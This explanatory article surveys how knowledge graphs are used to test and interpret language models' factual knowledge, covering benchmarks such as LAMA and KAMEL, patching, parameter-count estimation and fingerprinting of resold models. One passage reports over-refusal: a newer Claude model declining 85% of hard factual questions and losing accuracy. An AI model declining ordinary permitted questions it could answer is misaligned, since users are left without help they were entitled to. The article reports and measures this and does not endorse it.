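# Using knowledge graphs to interpret what language models know and how they reason

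## Knowledge graphs, language models and how they can be compared

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts stored as labelled links between named things. A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. During training, a great deal of factual information ends up in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. People can look up a fact directly in a graph but not in a model's weights, so researchers often compare the model with a graph to find out which facts it has learned, where the network holds them and whether it combines them to answer a question. The comparison takes care because the two store information in such different forms.

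The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back at least to 1972, but its current use dates from 2012, when Google announced a product of that name. Its definition remains contested. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, define it broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes stand for entities and whose edges stand for relations between them.

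### Entities, triples and paths

An entity is anything that has its own entry in the graph, such as a person, a city or a prize. A relation is a named type of link, such as "place of birth". A single fact joins two entities by a relation, and its three parts (subject, relation, object) make up a triple. Six triples are enough for a small graph:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | place of birth | Warsaw |
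| Marie Curie | spouse | Pierre Curie |
| Pierre Curie | place of birth | Paris |
| Warsaw | country | Poland |
| Paris | country | France |
| Poland | capital | Warsaw |

If $E$ is the set of entities and $R$ is the set of relations, the graph is a set of triples $G \subseteq E \times R \times E$. Real graphs also allow the object to be a plain value, such as a date or a number. The order within a triple matters, since (Warsaw, country, Poland) is true but (Poland, country, Warsaw) is false.

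A path is a chain of triples in which the object of one is the subject of the next. For example, (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, country, Poland) form a path. Answering the question "Which country is Marie Curie's birthplace in?" requires both triples. Warsaw, which connects them but does not appear in the question, is the bridge entity.

A user searches a graph by writing a triple with a variable in one of its places. The pattern (Marie Curie, place of birth, ?x) returns Warsaw. Adding a second pattern, (?x, country, ?y), returns Poland as well. Knowledge graphs and language models can be compared because a factual question for a language model has much the same form, a triple with a gap in it.

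Hogan and colleagues define an ontology as a formal representation of what the terms in a graph mean. Work on language models mostly uses the word more narrowly, for the list of entity types and relations that a graph allows. An ontology may also include rules about which types a relation can join. If "place of birth" must link a person to a place, and Warsaw is recorded as someone's place of birth, software can infer that Warsaw is a place even if no triple records that.

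Three features of graphs cause problems when they are used with a language model. The first is how they name entities. Wikidata, the largest free graph, identifies each entity by an arbitrary code (Q2887 for Santiago de Chile) and attaches labels and aliases to the code. It has two entries with the label "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album. A language model receives only the string of characters, so someone has to decide which entity an answer refers to.

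Missing triples also complicate the comparison. Most large graphs follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may still be true, whereas the closed-world assumption treats it as false. Under the open-world assumption, a model's answer that matches nothing in the graph is unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong.

The last is context. Hogan and colleagues point out that many facts, and arguably all of them, hold only relative to a time, a place or a source. The graph above places Warsaw in Poland, which is true now, but the city belonged to the Russian Empire in 1867, when Marie Curie was born. A model that answers "the Russian Empire" is therefore historically correct, even though it contradicts the path in the graph.

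### The main public graphs

Four graphs recur throughout this research. One is Wikidata, which began in 2012. The Wikimedia Foundation hosts it, and volunteers and automated programs edit it. By October 2026 it had more than 123 million entries, including dictionary entries for words as well as people, places and topics. About a third of its items are bibliographic records of scholarly articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026). These records are of little use for testing general knowledge, and in January 2026 the Foundation finished moving them to a separate query service.

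Freebase was an earlier project of the same kind. The company Metaweb launched it in 2007, Google bought it in 2010, and it held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities when editing ended on 31 March 2015 (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, *From Freebase to Wikidata*, 2016). Researchers can still download the final copy from Google's *Data Dumps* page, but its facts stop in 2015.

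DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, largely from the summary boxes beside the articles. OpenLink Software's *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* (2025) reports 1.32 billion triples and 33.3 million entities for the June 2025 release. Totals depend heavily on what one counts, and *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives DBpedia's size as 3.8 million entities and 75 million assertions.

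ConceptNet covers the everyday meanings of words, while the other three mostly cover named things. A typical triple is (dog, HasA, tail). In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) counted over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes, with a core set of 36 relations. The nodes are words and phrases, usually not separated by sense, so the metal "lead" and the verb "lead" share a node. These nodes are closer to what a language model receives than Wikidata's codes are, but they are ambiguous.

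All four graphs have gaps and errors, and none is a neutral inventory of facts. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues explain that Wikidata's statements record claims from sources, which may contradict each other, as with rival accounts of a disputed border. The graphs' ontologies also differ. In the summer of 2015, Freebase had around 37,700 relations and Wikidata about 1,800. Freebase's relation for parents also covered step-parents, while Wikidata had separate relations for father and mother. A model's answer about somebody's parents could therefore match one graph but not the other.

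### From text to next-token probabilities

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool that lets non-experts experiment on a model's internals. A language model then converts each token into a list of numbers, thousands in a large model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

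Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of the same token and earlier ones, never later ones. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately. Both parts add their result to what was already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

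$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}},$$

where the two added terms come from attention and from the feed-forward network. After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the hidden state into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L)).$$

Here $\operatorname{LN}$ rescales the hidden state, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

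Nothing in this computation resembles a row in a table of facts. Each weight is one entry in a large matrix. It multiplies one number, and the product is added to thousands of others. In a standard model, the same layer weights process a sentence about Marie Curie, a recipe and a page of computer code, so changing one weight typically alters many predictions slightly and cannot be interpreted as adding or removing one birthplace. "Warsaw" gets a high score only when a particular prompt produces a particular pattern of numbers across the model's layers. Hidden states are more useful to examine because they belong to a particular text, but their individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning either. Some researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features, which are easier to interpret.

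A graph either contains a triple or lacks it, whereas a language model's softmax gives every token some probability. After "Marie Curie was born in the city of", the model assigns some probability to Warsaw and Paris, and some even to an irrelevant word like "banana". Before researchers can report that a model "knows" a triple, they have to choose a rule that turns probabilities into a yes or a no, such as requiring the correct name to rank first, and the amount of knowledge they report depends on that rule.

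### Patching

Researchers use patching, which some papers call activation patching or causal tracing, to find out which hidden states matter for an answer. They replace a hidden state and check whether the model's prediction changes. Lincroft and colleagues give an example. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". Finally, the model processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the prediction changes from Rome to Paris, that one hidden state was enough to produce the other answer in this context. If the prediction doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

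A single swap shows little, so researchers repeat it across layers, tokens and many pairs of prompts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how repeating the procedure over many components can pick out the circuits behind factual recall. Even a clean result can be ambiguous. A hidden state at the word "Tower" may carry everything the model has retrieved about the building, or only enough to identify it, in which case later layers still have to look up the city. In either case, the swap would change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. To distinguish the two, researchers compare results across layers and across questions about different relations of the same entity.

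The logit lens reads a hidden state without changing the model's computation. It takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which converts hidden states into token scores. This gives a rough reading of what the state contains. *PatchLens* shows that reading a state and intervening with it can give different results. In its demonstration, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the hidden state at "Tower" in layer 20. But when the experimenters moved that state into the Colosseum sentence, the model predicted "Paris".

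### Three roles for a graph

Researchers use knowledge graphs to study language models in three ways. The oldest and simplest is to use a graph as a source of questions with known answers. A researcher takes a triple from a reference graph, hides the object, phrases the rest as a question or an unfinished sentence, and checks the model's answer. This produces thousands of questions, sorted by relation, with little effort. But the test cannot reveal knowledge that is missing from the reference graph. Hu and colleagues call this an availability bias, because the results cover only topics that the experimenter had already thought of. They found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had substantial knowledge about art periods and hobbies that existing graphs did not cover.

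Their remedy uses the graph in another way, as a format for recording what a model says. They ask the model for facts and write the replies as triples, so that a statement about Nelson Mandela's Nobel Peace Prize becomes (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). Researchers can search the extracted graph, count its triples and compare them with Wikidata. The graph records only the model's outputs, and an invented fact can be written as a triple as easily as a true one. The format is also no evidence that the network stores anything as triples.

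A graph can also supply labels and paths for describing the model's computation, which help researchers who patch hidden states decide what to look for. With the relation labels, they can test whether the same layers matter for every "place of birth" question, and the path from Marie Curie to Poland suggests that a representation of Warsaw might appear along the way. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls the structure of a graph a "natural interpretive tool" for language models. "Natural" is generous, because the structure comes from the people who designed the ontology, and the network may use different categories or reach Poland by a route that no path in the graph describes.

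All of this differs from the more common way of combining the two, which is to supply a graph to the model at run time. *Position* (2026), a survey of what graphs can do for language models, discusses systems such as GraphRAG, which feed information from a graph into the model to ground its answers in facts. In Think-on-Graph, as *Semantic Bundling* (2026) describes it, the model searches the graph step by step for evidence while it answers. These systems are meant to improve answers. If the prompt already contains the triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), a correct reply may just be copied from it, so the reply is not evidence of the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights alone. An auditor can still use the log of retrieved triples to see what evidence the model was given, but not to tell whether the model relied on it.

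### Stating, holding and using a fact

Saying that a model "knows" a fact can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. The first is that the model states the fact, meaning it produces it as output, for instance by completing "Marie Curie was born in the city of" with "Warsaw". Questions and graphs extracted from the model measure this. The result can change with the wording of the prompt, and a lucky guess looks the same as a stored fact.

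A model holds a fact internally when its weights or hidden states contain the information, whether or not the output shows it. For example, a model might fail on one phrasing of the birthplace question even though a researcher can read "Warsaw" from its hidden states. The logit lens and similar methods try to detect such information, but information that a researcher can read out may play no part in the model's answer. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information the model relies on may not show up as a top-ranked token, so a failed reading does not prove that the information is absent.

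Using a fact in reasoning is the most demanding of the three. Suppose a model correctly answers that Marie Curie's birthplace is in Poland. It may have retrieved Warsaw and then Warsaw's country, or it may have relied on a direct association between "Marie Curie" and "Poland", which often occur together in text, without using the birthplace. A researcher can test this by replacing the model's internal representation of Warsaw with that of Paris. If the answer changes from Poland to France, the model was using the birthplace. Asking the model to write out its steps is less conclusive, because it may write "She was born in Warsaw, which is in Poland", matching a path in the graph at every step, even when the answer came from the direct association.

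## Turning graph facts into test questions

A factual probe is a question or unfinished sentence that asks a model for the missing part of a triple. Every step in writing and grading a probe involves a choice that can raise or lower the model's score.

### From a triple to a score

To test whether a model knows birthplaces, a researcher first samples triples with that relation, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). Many benchmarks keep only triples whose facts also appear in Wikipedia. Most models train on Wikipedia, so they have had a chance to learn these facts.

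The researcher then writes a template for the relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". Software replaces [S] with the subject's name and leaves the object blank, which gives "Marie Curie was born in ___". One template covers every triple with the same relation. This saves labour, but a badly worded template can lower the score for the whole relation.

The software marks the model's reply by comparing it with the correct entity's main label and, in more careful tests, with the aliases in the graph. Without the aliases, "Warszawa" would be marked wrong when the main label is "Warsaw". The researcher then averages the results, often within each relation first and then across relations, so that a relation with a thousand triples doesn't outweigh one with fifty.

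### LAMA

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced this approach with a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. LAMA has four sources:

| Source | Type of fact | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx | Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text | 41 relations, at most 1,000 facts each |
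| Google-RE | Facts that people extracted from Wikipedia | 3 relations: place of birth, date of birth, place of death |
| ConceptNet | Everyday relations between words | 16 relations |
| SQuAD | Reading-comprehension questions | 305 questions, rewritten as sentences with a gap |

Most later papers use only the T-REx part. The best model in the study was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters (weights). BERT learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next word. For each probe, the researchers ranked a fixed list of about 21,000 tokens by the probability the model gave them, and checked where the correct object ranked.

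Precision at 1, written P@1, is the share of probes for which the correct object comes first:

$$
P@1 = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,r,o) \in D_r} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{rank}(o \mid s, r) = 1\big].
$$

Here $R$ is the set of tested relations, $D_r$ is the set of test triples for relation $r$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the correct object ranks first and 0 otherwise. For P@10, the indicator is 1 if the correct object ranks in the top ten. When a question has several correct objects, the software removes all but the one being tested before ranking, so that placing another correct answer higher doesn't lower the model's score.

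BERT-large reached a P@1 of 32.3% on the Wikidata part, according to *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022). Choosing at random from 21,000 tokens would give almost zero. A relation extractor, a program that turns sentences into triples, is a stronger baseline. Petroni and colleagues gave the extractor sentences known to state the test facts and helped it match names to entities, but BERT-large performed about as well without those sentences. It did very poorly on some relations, especially those where a subject can have several objects and an object can have several subjects.

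Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better template might bring out an answer that theirs missed. That is a reasonable way to interpret wrong answers, but some of the correct ones may be lucky guesses, which inflate the score.

A more serious restriction is that every answer had to be a single token in the vocabularies of all the tested models. Such tokens are mostly common words, so the answers for geographical relations are often countries or large, well-known cities, as Kalo and Fichtel point out. The test would usually leave out the birthplace of someone born in a small village.

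### KAMEL: long answers and several answers

Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL to lift this restriction. It covers 234 Wikidata relations with 200 test questions each. A question can have up to ten correct answers, and answers average almost five tokens. The software accepts any alias in Wikidata, such as "USA" for the United States of America. It also drops triples that give the answer away, such as (Kenya national rugby league team, sport, rugby league).

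The models in this study generate free text, which is harder to mark than a single word filled into a gap. Kalo and Fichtel therefore put up to ten solved examples of the same relation before each question, with the answers separated by semicolons, and the model tends to copy this format. A full-sentence reply, such as "Natalie Portman speaks English and French", would score zero, but they found that this hardly ever happened.

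For questions with several answers, the score combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gives. Kalo and Fichtel use Natalie Portman's languages as an example. The correct answers are English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that replies "English; Spanish; French; Italian" has three correct answers out of the four it gave, so its precision is 75%. It found three of the five languages, so its recall is 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

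$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.
$$

KAMEL was much harder than LAMA. OPT-13b, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, scored 52.9% on LAMA but only 24.0% on KAMEL's questions about the same 40 relations, and 17.6% on all 234. LAMA's easy answers had evidently inflated the models' scores. Marking had a smaller effect. Without the aliases, the 17.6% would have been 16.1%.

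Accuracy also varied widely between relations. OPT-13b scored 93% on animal breeds, but most of the animals were racehorses, and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds. It scored 0% on people's years of birth, and its guesses were off by 59 years on average. Always giving the most common object for each relation would have scored 9.7% overall, so much of the 17.6% average may not reflect knowledge of individual entities.

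### Wrong answers and missing answers

KAMEL samples its subjects at random, so one score mixes famous entities with obscure ones. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates them by sorting about 18,000 questions into head, torso and tail by popularity, with the least popular entities in the tail. All 16 models tested were far from perfect, and they were weakest on facts about torso and tail entities.

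Head-to-Tail also changed the scoring. LAMA and KAMEL count a wrong answer and a missing one alike, but a user who reads a false birthplace is worse off than one who reads "I don't know". Sun and colleagues therefore report three rates. If a model answers $c$ questions correctly and $w$ wrongly out of $n$, and gives no answer to the remaining $m$, then

$$
A = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad H = \frac{w}{n}, \qquad M = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad A + H + M = 1.
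$$

$A$ is accuracy, $H$ is the hallucination rate and $M$ is the missing rate. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 35 | 5 |
| No answer | 5 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 37% | 8% |
| Score if each wrong answer costs one point | 25 | 55 |

The models have the same accuracy, but more than a third of Model A's answers are false. It is harder to tell which model knows more, because some of Model A's 60 correct answers may be lucky guesses, and Model B may know the answers to some of the 35 questions it declined. Penalising wrong answers favours Model B, but the test designer has to choose the size of the penalty.

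### Scores of recent models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports the broadest recent results, covering 201 models from 27 vendors. Of the benchmark's 1,400 questions, 557 come from Wikidata, 345 are about computer scientists in bibliographic databases, 401 were written by GPT-5, and the other 97 are mostly handwritten. GPT-5's questions make up most of the easy levels because about 82% of what it produced was easy, even when Li asked for obscure facts. Most of the harder questions therefore had to come from databases.

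Li divided the questions into seven tiers of difficulty using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. The table shows typical questions and the accuracy of a large and a small Google model from 2025.

| Tier | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
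|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 99% | 87% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 95% | 62% |
| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 82% | 30% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 58% | 10% |
| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 22% | 3% |

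Questions about common facts no longer distinguish these models. Averaged over the tiers, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4%, Claude Fable 5 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5%. Li left the Gemini 3 models out of this ranking because Gemini 3.1 Pro was a landmark, which inflates its score on tier 6. The best models answered only 22% to 28% of tier 7 questions correctly, and Li attributes part of that to luck and a few misplaced easy questions. The results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

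Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reached 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached only 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. They resemble Models A and B above, except that here the caution also lowered accuracy. Li thinks most of the gap reflects a policy of declining, but nobody can confirm from the answers alone that Sonnet 4 still holds the facts. Vendors differ greatly in how often their models decline instead of answering wrongly. On tiers 5 to 7, 98% to 99% of GPT-4.1's failures were wrong answers, compared with an average of 11% for Claude models.

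### Popular entities and frequently stated facts

Li compared the share of models that answered each Wikidata question correctly with the popularity of the entity. That share correlated moderately with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity ($r = 0.50$). It correlated more strongly with English Wikipedia page views ($r = 0.77$), based on 78 questions with page-view data.

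The popularity of an entity doesn't help equally with all its facts, however. Li compared questions that ask for a name with questions that ask for a year:

| Wikipedia editions covering the entity | Correct on names | Correct on years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Li proposes that models' accuracy on a fact depends on how often the training text states that particular fact. Thousands of texts name a famous bridge, for example, but few give the year it opened. Consistent with this explanation, models did better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' popularity would predict, and worse on the founding years of towns, which tend to be given only in the history section of an article. Li did not count mentions in any training data, so the explanation remains an inference from indirect evidence.

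The results for computer scientists support the same conclusion. Citation counts and a related index of research output explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a person. Many more models recognised researchers associated with widely used software, or with their own Wikipedia page, than their citations suggested. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognised people with common East Asian names about half as often as people with unusual names. The models may have trouble telling namesakes apart, which they have to do from text, whereas a graph uses entity codes.

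### Estimating a model's size

Li mainly wanted to estimate how many parameters a model has, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure museum. Earlier studies found that models can store only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so Li argued that a model that knows more rare facts should be larger.

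To turn this into a measurement, Li took 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores:

$$
A = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N,
$$

where $A$ is accuracy averaged over the seven tiers and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Solving for $N$ gives an estimate for a model of unknown size. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, so

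$$
N = 10^{(0.826 - 0.242)/0.159} \approx 4{,}700,
$$

or 4.7 trillion parameters. Li checked the method by leaving out each of the 93 models in turn and predicting its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of them. The 90% prediction interval spans about a factor of three in either direction, which for GPT-5.5 means anything from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only a couple of the models of known size have a trillion parameters or more, so the line has little support where the largest commercial models lie.

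The first version of the paper, in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two faults. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers shared a name. They also found that the scoring code didn't match the paper's description. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero.

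This had a large effect because the models that guess and fail on the hard tiers are mostly small. Raising their scores flattened the fitted line, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC warned against trusting that figure either, and took the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for such models. Li replied that an AI agent had helped to produce the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

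The current version removes 89 doubtful questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers. This simplifies the scoring but leaves open how to treat a refusal. With no penalty, Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, and 538 billion for the more cautious Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, and negative tier scores again raised to zero, both estimates are 1.2 trillion.

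One result did hold up when Sturb and LawrenceC checked it. Among open models of the same size, newer ones recall no more rare facts than older ones, even though they do much better on reasoning tests. This supports the idea that size limits factual recall, and it doesn't depend on the estimates for closed models.

### Checking which model a service runs

Wrong answers can also help identify a model. Li found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong. For models from different companies, the median was zero. *KBF* (Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such answers to check online services that resell access to other companies' models, because a reseller could charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one.

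Their probes have the form of a triple with a hidden object, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, but they don't come from a knowledge graph. The genuine model, reached through an official service, generates obscure numerical facts in 15 subject areas. The auditor then asks it about each fact again under varied settings and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. The stored answer may be false, because the test only measures agreement with the genuine model. In most cases the auditor also discards questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

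The best questions are about facts near the limit of what a model can recall. Every good model gives the same answers about common facts, and a model gives inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. In a comparison of four models on questions between these extremes, each model repeated its own answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

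Before the audit, the auditor puts the questions to the genuine model once more to see how often it departs from its stored answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.3% of 224 questions. A statistical margin for error raises this to an upper bound, $p_0$, of about 4.4%. The auditor then questions the reseller's service and counts the mismatches, $k$, among $n$ usable answers. The audit flags the service if a genuine model would rarely produce so many:

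$$
\Pr(X \ge k) < 0.05, \qquad X \sim \operatorname{Binomial}(n, p_0).
$$

Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 models. The audit caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. A later round with 28 models also produced no false alarms, and auditing one of them, GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67. Among real resellers, the test flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, and one supposed Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the genuine model on 43.8% of the answers.

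A flag shows that a service answers differently, but not why. The service may run another model or use settings that change the answers. A genuine model failed when a prompt asked for approximate figures. The stated error rate is only approximate, because the binomial formula treats the answers as independent even though the auditor sends the questions in batches of ten.

The test is weaker when the replacement is better than the advertised model, because a stronger model often gets the same facts right. It missed 13 of 85 such upgrades, and in ten of those the advertised model was the small GPT-4.1-nano. Stored answers can also go out of date. About six months after the first tests, 10 of 11 services still matched their stored answers, but GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A reseller that recognises the questions could also pass the test by sending only those to the genuine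 model. Auditors can make this harder by generating fresh questions and rewording them, but Fang and colleagues don't claim protection against a reseller that recognises every question.

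## Separating stored facts from wording effects and guesses

A model may answer a factual probe correctly by guessing, or incorrectly only because the template is poor. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) reports an extreme case of a poor template. For citizenship, LAMA uses "[S] is [O] citizen", and BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, got none of the 966 questions right. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen it answered "Danish", an adjective, although LAMA accepts only the names of countries. With the template "[S] is a citizen of [O]", the same model scored 41.5%. The higher score isn't a clean measure of stored facts either, because a model can often guess people's countries from their names.

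### Searched and trained prompts

If a model misses a fact because the template is badly worded, a better template should elicit it. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better templates by searching Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject [S] and the object [O] of a known triple and turning the connecting words into a template. They also translated LAMA's templates into German and back to get paraphrases. They tested the candidates on about a thousand other Wikidata triples per relation and kept those that worked best. For the developer of DirectX, BERT ranked Intel first with LAMA's template, but it ranked Microsoft, the correct answer, first with "[O] released the [S]". Using the best single template for each relation raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several raised it to 39.6%.

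*AutoPrompt* (2020) uses prompts that don't have to make sense. A program puts a few placeholder tokens after the subject, then repeatedly swaps one of them for the token that should most increase the probability of the correct answers in a set of training triples. For the relation between musicians and the genre they play, this produced "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto", followed by a blank for the answer. Prompts generated this way scored 43.3%.

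Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, dispenses with words altogether. It directly adjusts the lists of numbers that stand for the prompt's tokens, without requiring them to match any word. The model's weights stay fixed. If a relation has $n$ training pairs $(s_i, o_i)$ and the prompt consists of the adjustable lists $v_1, \dots, v_m$, training looks for

$$
\min_{v_1,\dots,v_m} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(o_i \mid s_i, v_1, \dots, v_m),
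$$

which means making the correct objects as probable as possible. OptiPrompt reached 48.6%.

*AutoPrompt* concludes from such gains that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. But these methods train the prompt on facts, so some of the answers may come from the prompt rather than the model.

### What the prompt has learned

Zhong and colleagues found that training triples often help a program answer test questions even when none of those triples appear in the test. Researchers had assumed that such triples were harmless, since learning that Dante came from Florence shouldn't help a program work out where John Donne came from. The training triples help because some answers are much more common than others. In LAMA, the answer is Antarctica for about 72% of the questions about continents and French for 60% of those about native languages. A program that always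 gives the most common answer in the training triples scores 17.3% on LAMA. A simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%, partly by learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

To find out whether prompts learn such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained them on a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network holds no facts, so every correct answer must come from what the prompt learned. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the questions right, compared with 50.8% on the pretrained BERT-base. The difference between these scores does not measure how much knowledge BERT stores, since BERT may also have learned many of the facts that the prompt could guess.

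They therefore split LAMA into "easy" and "hard" questions. A question is easy if the simple classifier can answer it, or if a BERT with random weights or random token representations can answer it after training on the same triples. All other questions are hard.

| Prompt | Correct on the 10,546 easy questions | Correct on the 23,493 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's handwritten templates | 41.5% | 24.3% |
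| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten templates by 27 points on the easy questions but only 2 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt gains almost 9 points on the hard questions, which is better evidence that it recovers facts the templates missed. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a stronger classifier might guess some of the hard answers too.

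Testing a prompt on the random network can also understate how much the prompt itself determines the answers. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, apparently because the search is harder there. But on the real BERT, its prompt for "position held" ("explorers voting municipal → consecrated") produced the answer "bishop" for every subject in the test. That prompt scored 27.2% because about that share of the subjects were bishops.

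### Removing the subject

The bishop prompt would give the same answer without its subject, which suggests testing ordinary templates by removing theirs. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) masked the subject in prompts to BERT-large, leaving sentences like "___ was born in ___", and compared the model's predictions for the second gap with its predictions when the subject was included. The two distributions of predictions had a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

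They also built a second test set with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but with every answer equally common within its relation. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set. The five most common correct answers covered 8% of the questions in an average relation, but the five answers the model gave most often made up 52% of its predictions. Prompts that scored better often just produced predictions closer to LAMA's most common answers. For the relation "work location", the template "[S] was born in [O]" scored 40.3%, while "[S] used to work in [O]" scored 11.0%.

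Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, turn the comparison into a score for each fact. They divide the probability of the correct object by its probability when the subject is unspecified, and again by its probability when the relation is unspecified:

$$
\text{KaRR}(s,r,o) = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid r)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid s,r)}{P(o \mid s)}}.
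$$

Suppose a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", gives it a probability of 0.20, and Adam Doe does come from London. If the model gives London 0.18 on average across other names, the first ratio is only about 1.1, so the name has hardly affected the answer. If it gives Warsaw 0.60 for Marie Curie and 0.005 for other people, the ratio is 120. A test that checks only the top answer would mark both as correct and treat them alike. (These probabilities are invented, but Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use "London" for Adam Doe as an example of an answer that comes from the template alone.)

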